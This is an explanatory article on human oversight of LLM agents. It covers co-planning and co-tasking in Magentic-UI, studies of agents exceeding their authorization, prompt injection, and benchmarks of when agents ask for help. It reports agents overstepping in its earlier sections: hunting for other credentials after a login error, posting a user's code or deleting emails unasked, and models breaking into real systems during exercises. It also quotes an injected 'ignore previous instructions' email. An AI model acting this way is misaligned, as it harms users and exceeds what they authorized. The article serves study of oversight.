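# Human-in-the-loop oversight of LLM agents: co-planning, co-tasking and action guards

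## What LLM agents do, and the case for keeping a person involved

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM agent is an LLM that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can choose and carry out actions until a task is done. Agents browse websites, write and run code, edit files and send messages. In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person stays in control of an agent while it works by settling the plan with it, interrupting it, approving its riskier actions and checking the result. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what the agent does wrong, and is usually the person who gave it the task.

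People already give agents a lot of work. The AI company Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with a program, called the harness, which gives it a list of tools and a format for requesting them. A request in that format, such as one to click a button, run a command or change a file, is called a tool call. The harness carries out the action and adds the outcome, called the observation, to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished, asks the user something, or reaches a limit on time or steps. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* describes this loop, which feeds the model's output back to it as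 new input, as the entire difference between an agent and a chatbot, which only returns text.

An agent's behavior depends on more than its model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components: the model, the harness (including the instructions and guardrails it imposes), the tools, and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer for governance as well as engineering, because a model proposes actions and affects things outside itself through the harness. People can often gain more control over an agent without changing its model. For example, an agent whose calendar tool can only read entries cannot send an invitation, even if it misreads a request.

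A parent might ask an agent to buy Saturday museum tickets for a family of two adults and two young children, and let it use a browser and a payment card. The first tool call might be a web search, and the observation a page of results, perhaps with a ticket reseller at the top. The model then picks a link, opens the calendar, selects a date and an entry time, sets the number of adult and child tickets, fills in the payment form and presses the purchase button. That might take twenty tool calls, and the parent specified almost none of them. The request didn't specify the entry time, whether the younger child needs a ticket, whether to include the special exhibition, or the most the parent would pay. The agent must either ask about each of these or make an assumption.

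Agents make such assumptions in practice. In a study reported in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), 12 people oversaw an experimental agent system working on several errands at once. One errand was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In one session, the agent looked up prices assuming that the user lived outside Washington state, although the request did not mention residence.

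### What changes when the model can act

If a chatbot gets a museum's opening hours wrong, a person can catch the error before acting on it. An agent that makes the same mistake can buy the tickets, and the user may not notice until the card is charged. An agent's error can also carry into later steps. If it selects the wrong Saturday, the price and confirmation page will match that date, and the agent may see nothing afterward that reveals the mistake. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the legal blog Inside Privacy, makes the general point that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

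Most of what agents do is reversible, though. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of nearly a million tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's public interface. It estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are rough because Claude classified each call in isolation and could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. About half the calls came from software engineering, where version control lets people restore earlier files, so agents that shop or handle correspondence may well take a higher share of irreversible actions. A rate of 0.8% is one action in 125, and an agent on a long task could take that many actions in a single run. In the museum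 case, the payment might be the only one of the twenty steps that is hard to undo.

An agent's technical permissions also tend to reach far beyond its task. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (November 2026) traces this to a difference in pace. In the workplaces it describes, organizations grant broad permissions by role and rarely change them, but they assign work by task, and tasks change by the hour. An agent assigned to one job on a system for building and releasing software may have an account that can cancel any job in the project. Likewise, the parent's card can buy an annual membership as easily as four day tickets, so access controls alone will not separate the purchase the parent wanted from the one they didn't.

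### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for blocking dangerous actions and distinguishes four reasons an agent might take one.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic notes that such behavior is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

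An agent may also misjudge how far the effects of an action will spread. In Anthropic's example, an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, which would have been fine to delete.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, file or tool output, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. For example, an agent searching an inbox might open an email in which an attacker tells it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's email in the same stream of text.

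The last cause is a misaligned model, which in the standard case pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic published the list, it said that it did not see this in practice. In September 2026, however, it described four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the exercise recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents fit this category somewhat awkwardly and look in part like an extreme and dangerous form of overeagerness.

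Several of these causes could lead to a harmful payment when the parent uses an agent to buy museum tickets. An overeager agent might buy a family membership because it is cheaper over a year. A mistaken one might book the following Saturday, and one that has read a malicious page might enter the card number on an impostor site. A check before each payment could stop all three, even if nobody knows the cause. But the person checking might not notice a problem, especially with the membership, for which the agent could offer a sensible-sounding reason.

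### How often agents exceed their authority

The largest relevant measurement is *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. They tested whether agents stay within the scope of a user's instruction. They expanded 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped into 286 tasks, in settings from travel to healthcare.

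Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorize. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one criterion, and as out of authorization if it contains at least one listed action, so a run can be both. In one example, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. The researchers deliberately left such actions technically possible in the test environment, but always provided a permitted route to the goal.

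The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of these runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst.

The 19.2% comes from tasks that are each based on a known failure and contain some pressure to repeat it, such as a vague instruction or a shortcut that is easier than the permitted route. The rate for ordinary errands is probably lower, so Zhang and colleagues' reading of the figure as one in every five tasks that a user delegates seems too strong. The figure may also undercount failures on the test tasks themselves, because the judges looked only for actions on each task's list and no run could continue much past five minutes.

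The comparisons within the benchmark are on firmer ground, since they hold the tasks fixed or match them in pairs:

- Finishing the job was no sign of staying in scope. Among completed runs, 19.1% overstepped.
- More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- On 87 matched pairs, ordinary pressures led agents out of scope more often than malicious injections did, at 23.5% against 17.6%.
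- Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest.

The last of these is the most encouraging for keeping a person involved, but also the easiest to overinterpret. The "user" was another language model following a near-fixed script. It answered whenever the agent contacted it and was told to refuse any listed action the agent proposed. A real parent might be unavailable, or might say yes without reading the request. Agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people should come before any causal claim.

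Newer models may do better. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model misbehaved at a rate of 2.4% on an internal set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not test Astra, but GPT-5.6 Sol produced the 10.5% figure, the lowest in the authorization study. The two tests measure different things, so it is unclear how far the 19.2% would fall with Astra, but a large drop is plausible.

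Some of this overreach does no obvious damage. Zhang and colleagues describe a woman who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing of value, but they argue that the agent has still wronged her in a sense, because she asked only for a recommendation and it made the decision itself. Someone who cares only about outcomes might not object. On their matched pairs, agents overstepped at statistically similar rates whether or not the action caused direct harm (17.9% and 20.8%), so how often agents overstep does not seem to depend much on the stakes.

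Overreach can also involve information. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task didn't require it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget. In the museum ticket example, the agent might search the parent's email for the children's dates of birth. The tickets and the charge would still be correct, so a parent who checked only the purchase would never find out about the search.

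### Magentic-UI and the argument for a person in the loop

Much of the work on how to involve a person draws on or resembles Magentic-UI, a team of agents led by an orchestrator. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* introduced it in May 2025 as an open-source research prototype. The orchestrator writes a step-by-step plan, assigns each step and tracks progress. Specialist agents carry out the steps. WebSurfer controls a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds and reads files. The orchestrator's list of team members also includes the user, with a description of what the user can do and when to ask, so it can assign steps to the user as it does to the agents. The user can edit the plan before work begins (co-planning) and take over the browser during the work (co-tasking). A check called an action guard determines which actions need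 the user's approval before they run. Users can also inspect the record of the work afterwards and run several tasks at once.

Mozannar and colleagues built the system around an argument about imperfect agents. In 2025 agents fell short of people at browsing, general computer use and software development, and they could do damage when they failed. Waiting for reliable agents would forgo what the current ones can do, and leaving the current ones alone would be unsafe. Their proposal was to combine the two parties, with a person supplying judgment at low cost and the agent supplying most of the labor. Agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The structure of the argument is the same for a better agent, although the quantities in it change. It needs four premises:

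1. Agents are useful, but they make errors.
2. A person can recognize the errors that matter.
3. The person, the agent or the software around it can pick out the moments that need a person.
4. The time that the person spends is less than the time that the agent saves.

If all four hold, a small amount of well-placed human involvement restores oversight and leaves most of the productivity gain in place.

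The premises depend on one another. Suppose that buying the tickets by hand would take the parent ten minutes. With the agent, the parent spends two minutes on the plan, one answering a question about entry times and one looking over the payment page, which saves six minutes. This assumes that something picked out those three moments. Without the third premise, the parent would have to watch all twenty steps and would save no time. The second premise is needed too, because a request for approval just before the payment does no good if the parent cannot tell the reseller's page from the museum's own. The time in the fourth premise has to include fixing any mistakes that get past the parent, which for a non-refundable ticket could take longer than buying the tickets by hand.

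Mozannar and colleagues also believe that even when agents become capable and reliable, human involvement "will remain essential for preserving human agency," for resolving unforeseen ambiguities, and for guiding agents as the world changes. Suppose the museum has sold out of Saturday morning tickets. A flawless agent could find every alternative, but it would still face a choice between the afternoon, when the younger child naps, and Sunday, when the grandparents are visiting. The parent may not have a preference until the question comes up. An agent that knew the family well might correctly guess the parent's answer, but it is debatable whether that would be enough. On Zhang and colleagues' view of the deleted emails, it would not be enough unless the parent had delegated that decision along with the errand.

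## Co-planning: agreeing on the plan before the agent acts

The case for keeping a person in the loop depends on finding moments that are worth the person's time. Co-planning uses the start of the task, which is the easiest such moment to find because every task has one and nothing has gone wrong yet. Mozannar and colleagues describe it as front-loading the effort of interaction. The user gives the task some attention early, hoping to give it less later and to get a better result.

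### The planning loop in Magentic-UI

A Magentic-UI session begins when the user types a request and attaches any necessary files. The orchestrator answers a simple question directly. If the request is too vague to act on, such as "book a flight", it asks a clarifying question. Otherwise it writes a plan, and it can search the web and look up plans from earlier tasks as it writes.

A plan is an ordered list of steps, each with an assigned agent, a short title and details. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer-using agents. Step 1 goes to WebSurfer, with details that specify the keywords to search for and the information to collect. Step 2 goes to Coder, which turns the results into a file with columns for title, authors, date, abstract and link. In the team's tests in spring 2025, the median plan also had two steps on three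 of the four benchmarks, and the longest plans on those three had nine.

The user can edit the plan by hand, rewriting, adding, deleting or reordering steps. They can also type the change as a chat message or have the orchestrator regenerate the whole plan, with or without feedback. The orchestrator then presents an updated plan for review. This repeats until the user presses "Accept" or types the word, and no step runs before that.

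The orchestrator can return to planning after the user accepts the plan. During execution, it tracks the current step and, at each round, fills in a progress ledger that records whether the task needs a new plan, whether the current step is complete, and which agent should do what next. If the task needs a new plan, the orchestrator writes one and waits for the user's approval. If the step is complete, it moves to the next, and after the last step it writes the final answer.

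This return to planning also works as a safety check. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI against attacks, including fake browser updates and prompt injections. In more than half of the scenarios, the system drafted a new plan and waited for approval. This protects users only if they read the new plan, and three of the 12 participants in the team's user study found it excessive to approve a plan change they had just requested.

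### Plain language or a program

A plan could instead be a computer program, which can contain branches, loops and parallel work. A program for the museum tickets could try Saturday morning, switch to the afternoon if the morning is sold out, and stop if the total passes a limit. But many parents could not read it, let alone edit it safely. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain-language steps, which the user and the agent share. The drawback is that the steps run in one fixed order, without branches or parallel work. A parent can still write "if the morning is sold out, try the afternoon" in a details field, but the agent has to interpret the condition, and the software has no separate branch to enforce it.

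For the museum tickets, the orchestrator might propose this:

| Step | Agent | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WebSurfer | Find Saturday tickets | Search for the museum's tickets and open a page that sells them for this Saturday. |
| 2 | WebSurfer | Select the tickets | Choose an entry time and add two adult and two child tickets. |
| 3 | WebSurfer | Buy the tickets | Enter the payment details and complete the purchase. |

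The parent notices that step 1 would allow a reseller, changes its details to "Go to the museum's own website and open the ticket calendar for this Saturday," and accepts the plan. The edit takes a few seconds. Without it, the parent might have had to recognize a reseller's payment page later, which is harder.

Step 2 is still vague, though, so the agent will pick the entry time and will buy two child tickets even if the younger child gets in free. Co-planning resolves only the ambiguities that someone notices, and the parent, who was thinking about resellers, missed both of these even though they were visible in the plan.

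### Saved plans

After a task, the user can press a "Learn Plan" button. A language model then reads the full session record, including the user's messages, and writes a more direct plan for reaching the same result. The model is instructed to use as few steps as possible, include any useful web addresses and button names, and leave out the final answer. Magentic-UI stores the plan with a description of the task in a gallery, where the user can inspect and edit it. A saved museum plan might include the address of the ticket calendar, so the parent would not have to rule out resellers again.

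The user can rerun a saved plan as it is, or attach it to a new request as a guide, for example to buy tickets for another date. The interface suggests relevant plans as the user types. Users can also switch on automatic retrieval. A language model then restates the new task in general terms and lists its topics. The software converts these topics into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and searches for saved plans whose topics have similar numbers. Another model call picks at most one relevant plan from the results, which the orchestrator uses as a hint when it writes the new plan.

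Mozannar and colleagues did not test saved plans with users, because their study was too short. One foreseeable problem is that a saved plan preserves old decisions along with the steps. A plan that leaves out a ticket for a two-year-old may be wrong once the child turns three, and a parent who remembers that the plan worked last time may read it less carefully.

### Four expected benefits

Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that co-planning helps in four ways. A plan can reveal that the user and the agent understand the request differently, before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task. Even when the request is clear, users can correct the agent's method using what they know. In the team's example, someone asks for a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that the official charger is sold only on Microsoft's site. In some fields,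 the user may also be the better planner. Finally, a plan makes monitoring easier, because the interface can show progress through the steps and the user knows roughly what should happen next.

As agents improve, the user's advantage in planning skill will probably shrink. But even a stronger model will need users to tell it their preferences, such as avoiding nap time. Participants in the Magentic-UI study mostly edited plans to add preferences of this kind, which suggests that people use co-planning mainly for the benefit that is more likely to last.

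### Dividing the steps between person and agent

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cocoa* that users and agents should be able to revise a plan while carrying it out, because the result of one step often changes what the next should be. Their system, also called Cocoa, puts the plan inside a document editor for scientific researchers. The agent proposes steps, and the researcher edits them and assigns each one to the agent or to themselves. In a literature review, the agent might search for papers and the researcher might decide which ones matter. The design borrows from computational notebooks, in which data scientists run a program one block at a time and look at each result before going on. A Cocoa user can likewise run one step, correct its output (for example, by adding a paper the agent missed), rerun the step, and change the rest of the plan.

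In a lab study with 16 researchers, Feng and colleagues found that Cocoa made the agent easier to steer than a strong chat-based alternative and was about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued dividing the work explicitly. Both studies were small, and the participants were experts working on problems they knew well. A parent buying tickets has less reason to take over a step, although it would be sensible for them to keep "choose the entry time" for themselves.

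Coding agents usually separate planning from acting more sharply. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the data company's coding agent starts implementing a task at once in its default mode. In plan mode, the agent can explore the code, search documentation and ask questions, but it cannot modify files, and it produces a plan for the user to approve before it writes any code. Claude Code has a similar plan mode among its permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines as settings for what Claude can do without asking first. Plan mode lets the agent study the code and propose a specific plan without the user having to worry about what it changes in the meantime.

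### Which kinds of editing work

Zeyu He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, sort the ways of changing a plan along three axes:

- Mode: the user either changes the plan directly (structural) or describes the change in words (semantic).
- Scope: the feedback applies to the whole plan (global) or to a part that the user selects (targeted).
- Level: an edit is a single operation, such as deleting a step (low), or a compound one, such as merging several steps or splitting one (high).

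The AMBIPOM prototype shows the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one agent, and each arrow shows the data that one subtask passes to another. The graph can therefore represent parallel work that Magentic-UI's list cannot.

The team recruited 13 people at a US industrial research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily. They had to answer eight questions, such as how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average, by fixing any errors in the plans they received. Each person answered four questions with a basic version of the system, which offered global feedback and low-level edits, and four with the full version, which added targeted feedback and high-level edits.

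The additional tools did not lead to better plans. Participants got the right answer on 71.2% of tasks with the basic version and 63.5% with the full one. With 52 tasks per version, that is a difference of four answers, which is too few to conclude that the tools did harm. The tools made direct editing feel less demanding (3.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale of mental effort). Time per task was a little over eight minutes with both versions.

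Participants saw global feedback as easy but risky. One likened it to "rolling a dice" and worried that the model would wreck the parts of the plan that already worked. Zeyu He and colleagues also ran a benchmark relevant to this worry. They damaged 200 correct plans to make 1,150 test cases and gave the planning model written instructions for each repair. When the model rewrote the entire plan, it preserved an average of at least 97% of the steps it should have left alone, for every type of repair. On the arithmetic problems, its full rewrites produced the right answer 84.0% of the time, compared with 54.5% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part, and 65.7% when it saw the full plan but rewrote only that part.

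So the participants may have been avoiding the more reliable method. But the benchmark's instructions were always correct and, for global feedback, gave the number of the faulty step. A real user has to find the fault first, and the participants checked intermediate results carefully early in a session but later tended to accept anything plausible.

### Whether people improve the plans they review

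In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 248 people recruited online. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, and worked in a simulation on six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the six initial plans had flaws. The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action, which gave four groups of about 60 people.

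The researchers rated every final plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. By this measure, participants were right about half the time in all four groups, so being able to edit the plan made no difference. The results varied widely between tasks, though. Where the initial plan was correct, 75% to 97% of participants had calibrated trust, depending on the task and group, compared with only 3% to 27% where it was flawed. People seem to have trusted most of the plans, good or bad. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

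Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to 3.6 in one comparison and 3.7 in the other. This was partly because three plans started with the top rating, so editing could not improve them. Of the three flawed plans, participants improved only the one for the currency task, which put two transactions into one step although the software could carry out only one action per step. No one who had to use that plan unchanged got a correct result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did, by splitting the step. In the alarm task, the initial plan was already right, and editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% among people who could not check the actions and from 89% to 82% among those who could. Taking part in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plan.

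It is unclear how much of this applies to current agents. Zeyu He and colleagues had three models write plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 67 faulty or unreadable plans, GPT-4o-mini wrote 28, and GPT-5-mini wrote five. As models improve, people have fewer flaws to catch and more good plans they could spoil, and the remaining flaws may be harder to see.

The experiment also left out much of what co-planning is for. Gaole He and colleagues gave participants fixed tasks with known right answers, so nobody had preferences or private knowledge to add. Their results are evidence against the idea that ordinary users are good at finding mistakes in an agent's plan, but they provide little evidence about whether a parent can use a plan to explain what they want.

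Users of Claude Code, who bring their own tasks, reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to take an individual action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than permission requests, many of which they seem to approve by reflex.

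That is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan simply to revise it. A developer who prefers a different software library might send a plan back without thinking it was wrong, but would have less reason to object to running a test. And people who ask for a plan have often already decided to spend time on it, while permission requests interrupt other work.

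The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that users engage with plans, but weak evidence that they find the errors in them. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and the plans got no better on average. To measure accuracy, Anthropic would have to plant faults in plans and count how many of them users caught. It has run a test of that kind on permission requests, but the article reports none for plans.

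Plans do have the advantage of coming earlier. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that an approval prompt can arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. By the time the agent asks to pay the reseller, it has chosen the seller, the date and the entry time, and the parent can only agree or refuse. At the planning stage, the parent can still easily change all of these. Zhu and Cai also caution that the tests of Magentic-UI do not show whether supervision that relies heavily on approvals stays effective over long periods or with many tasks. People may eventually tire of approving plans, just as they may tire of approving individual actions.

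### What a plan leaves out

Accepting a plan constrains the agent less than a user might expect. In Magentic-UI, an agent can take several actions within one step, and if something fails it can try another approach without going back to the orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues say that agents often did more in a step than its description entailed. While selecting the museum tickets, an agent might create an account, sign up for marketing emails or add a donation. None of this would contradict the plan, but a parent relying on the plan to predict the agent's actions would not expect it. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study also complained that the system did not take in their changes to the plan.

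A good plan can also fail in execution. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, 717 tasks had a plan with the top rating, and 235 of them (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures the agent chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, and in most of the others it could not produce a valid action at all. In the clearest case, a trip to Japan, the initial plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 3% to 6% of participants got a correct result if they had to accept the agent's choices, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could check each action. A current model would make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5 did, but reading the plan more carefully would still not reveal them, because a step such as "open the ticket calendar for this Saturday" reads the same whether the agent later clicks the right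 date or the wrong one.

A more detailed plan would expose more of these choices but take longer to review. The parent can check three steps in a few seconds, while a plan that listed all twenty tool calls might take nearly as long to review as buying the tickets would. Mozannar and colleagues suggest nesting plans, which could let users open only the parts they care about, or marking the steps that need feedback so that users can skip the rest. To mark those steps, the software would have to judge which ones matter before the agent has opened any pages.

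## Co-tasking: interrupting, taking over and being asked for help

Some important choices come up only after the agent has started. The museum may have sold out of Saturday morning tickets, or its website may require a login. In co-tasking, the person can interrupt the agent or take control from it at these moments, and the agent can ask the person a question or hand over a step.

### The execution loop

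Once the parent accepts the plan, Magentic-UI's orchestrator repeats a short cycle. In simplified form, the algorithm that Mozannar and colleagues give is:

```
i = 1
repeat:
    ledger = assess(task, plan, i)
    if ledger calls for a new plan:
        plan = new plan, with the user's approval
    else:
        if ledger marks step i complete:
            i = i + 1
            if no steps remain: return the final answer
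        send ledger.instruction to ledger.agent
```

Suppose step 1 is to open the museum's ticket calendar. In the first round, the orchestrator marks the step incomplete in the progress ledger and assigns WebSurfer to find the calendar. WebSurfer may click and scroll several times before it returns a list of its actions and a screenshot. In the second round, the orchestrator judges from the screenshot that the step is complete, moves to step 2 and tells WebSurfer to choose an entry time.

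If the calendar shows no morning tickets, the next ledger might call for a new plan or name the parent as the next agent. If it names the parent, the orchestrator sends them a question and reads the reply as it would a report from WebSurfer.

The assessment at the start of the loop is the weak point because it relies on what the agents send back. If WebSurfer picks the wrong Saturday and reports success, the orchestrator may well mark the step complete and move on, so someone outside the loop has to be able to interrupt.

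### When the person interrupts

Magentic-UI shows the browser live, with an animation that previews each action, and the parent can pause at any point. They can type a correction, such as "Saturday the 12th, not the 19th," or click on the right date themselves. The interface gives the user control of the browser as soon as they touch it, and displays a message saying that they are in control and should tell the agent about any changes. The agent resumes when the user sends a follow-up message.

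That reminder is easy to forget, and without it the agent may undo the user's correction. For example, a parent who takes over to fix the date might also remove one child ticket because the museum lets under-threes in free. If the parent then resumes without mentioning this, the agent will find one child ticket where the plan says two, and may add the other back.

In the team's 12-person study, participants mostly stepped in because the agent was slow or seemed to be making a mistake. One agent chose Monday prices for a weekend visit, and another looked for hotels on a blog instead of a travel site. A better model would remove many of these reasons, but not those of participants who took over to make a decision themselves, explore something that interested them, or keep a password from the agent.

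Stepping in does not fix errors in steps the agent has already completed. Four participants wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, especially when they had not been watching when the error occurred. Magentic-UI did not allow this, but the Cocoa document editor offers a similar feature.

### When the agent interrupts

The orchestrator decides when to call on the user based on a short description of the user's role. In this description, the user shares WebSurfer's browser but cannot write or run code. The orchestrator can ask the user for clarification if the task requires it, or for help if the agents are stuck, for example on a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from bots). Before asking, it is instructed to "do your best to complete the task with other agents".

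Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt the user as little as possible. In tests with simulated users, the system asked for help in at most 10% of tasks. But five of the 12 real participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One, who was looking for restaurant recommendations, would have liked the agent to ask about budget and diet. Two preferred several questions at once instead of one at a time.

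The rule probably makes the agent ask for help too rarely because it relies on failure as the signal, and an ambiguous request often causes no failure. The museum's calendar accepts bookings for both 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., so the agent can pick either and finish without getting stuck. It therefore has little reason to find out that the younger child naps in the afternoon.

The developers could rewrite the description to encourage more questions, but they would struggle to tell whether the new version was better. Mozannar and colleagues say the main obstacle is the lack of ground truth about when to interrupt. They chose their wording by trying the system informally, and suggest that simulated users could provide a more systematic test.

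### A rule for when to ask

Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, takes a more formal approach to when a model should pass a decision to a person. The model should defer when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake.

Say that a mistake with the museum tickets takes 20 minutes to put right and a question takes one minute of the parent's time. The agent should then ask only if the parent is more likely to be right by over 1/20, or five percentage points. With some invented probabilities:

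| Decision | Agent is right | Parent is right | Gain from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning or afternoon entry | 60% | 98% | 38 points | Yes |
| Ticket type for a seven-year-old | 97% | 99% | 2 points | No |
| Whether the seller is genuine | 90% | 80% | −10 points | No |

Asking about the entry time saves an average of 7.6 minutes of repair (38% of 20) and takes one minute of attention. Asking about the ticket type would be worthwhile only if mistakes took longer to fix. At 200 minutes per mistake, the threshold would fall to half a percentage point. In the last row, asking makes the outcome worse because the parent is a poorer judge than the agent.

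The underlying idea goes back at least to 1999, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can make the next move. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or prepared the appointment without asking, depending on that probability and the costs and benefits of each option. Horvitz also argued that software should time interruptions according to the user's attention, and that users should be able to stop the software easily.

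A classifier's developers can learn the two probabilities from data. If they have thousands of old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and a radiologist's reading of each, they can work out which kinds of image the radiologist reads better than the model. An agent's developers rarely have similar data, such as records of past museum bookings that show whether each parent would have preferred to be asked about the entry time. The agent must also estimate its own chance of being right, and that estimate may be very high even when it has misread the request.

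*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a simpler measure for software work, the value of clarification, defined as the expected loss without clarification minus the cost of clarifying. For the entry time, that is 40% of 20 minutes, minus one minute, or seven minutes. The deferral rule gives 6.6 minutes because it also allows for the parent being wrong. The difference is small here, but the simpler formula is accurate only if an answer eliminates the expected loss, and tests of coding agents suggest that it often doesn't.

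### Testing whether coding agents ask well

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request for new software and questions a simulated client until it is ready to start. A supervising model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. Two runs then continue from the same conversation, with no further contact with the client. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants. Keeping the runs separate prevents those questions from giving the agent hints as it writes the software.

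GPT-6 Astra ranked first of nine models on both measures, scoring 87.5% on understanding and completing 67 of the 100 tasks. Even the best agent therefore finished its conversation with gaps in its understanding, either because it had not asked or because it had misunderstood. Models that understood more also built more working software, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores. This does not show that better questions caused the better software, because stronger models may be better at both.

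Li and colleagues also looked at when requirements emerged in the original conversations between clients and freelancers. Of the requirements that emerged after the first request, an average of 69.2% did so in the first quarter of the conversation's time span. This supports asking early, as co-planning does, but almost a third emerged later.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests agents on tasks that each contain "blockers," meaning missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent can discover only by working on the task. Human reviewers have confirmed the blockers, so the benchmark supplies some of the ground truth that Magentic-UI's developers lacked.

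Its main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's questions that address a real blocker) and recall (the share of blockers that the agent asks about), so it stays low if either one is low. On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks 20 questions and covers all four scores 0.33. An agent that asks only one question, which addresses a real blocker, scores 0.40, and one that asks four questions and covers three blockers scores 0.75.

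Scale AI found three patterns of failure. Some agents were confident in wrong beliefs and did not detect that anything was missing. Some recognized that they were uncertain but made the error anyway. Others asked broad, imprecise questions and did not correct themselves. The second pattern is a problem for any rule that relies on confidence alone, because recognizing their uncertainty did not stop those agents from making the error.

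However, when Scale AI trained a mid-sized model by rewarding it for asking well, its questions and success rate both improved, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. This suggests developers can fix poor judgment about when to ask. But Ask-F1, as described, counts every blocker equally, so an agent could score well and still miss the one question that would have saved the parent from a non-refundable ticket.

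### What happens if the person does nothing

Systems that let a person supervise a browser agent differ most in what they do when the person doesn't respond. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University in which the agent highlights the item it plans to click, explains why, and waits for up to five seconds. It then goes ahead unless the user pauses or rejects the action.

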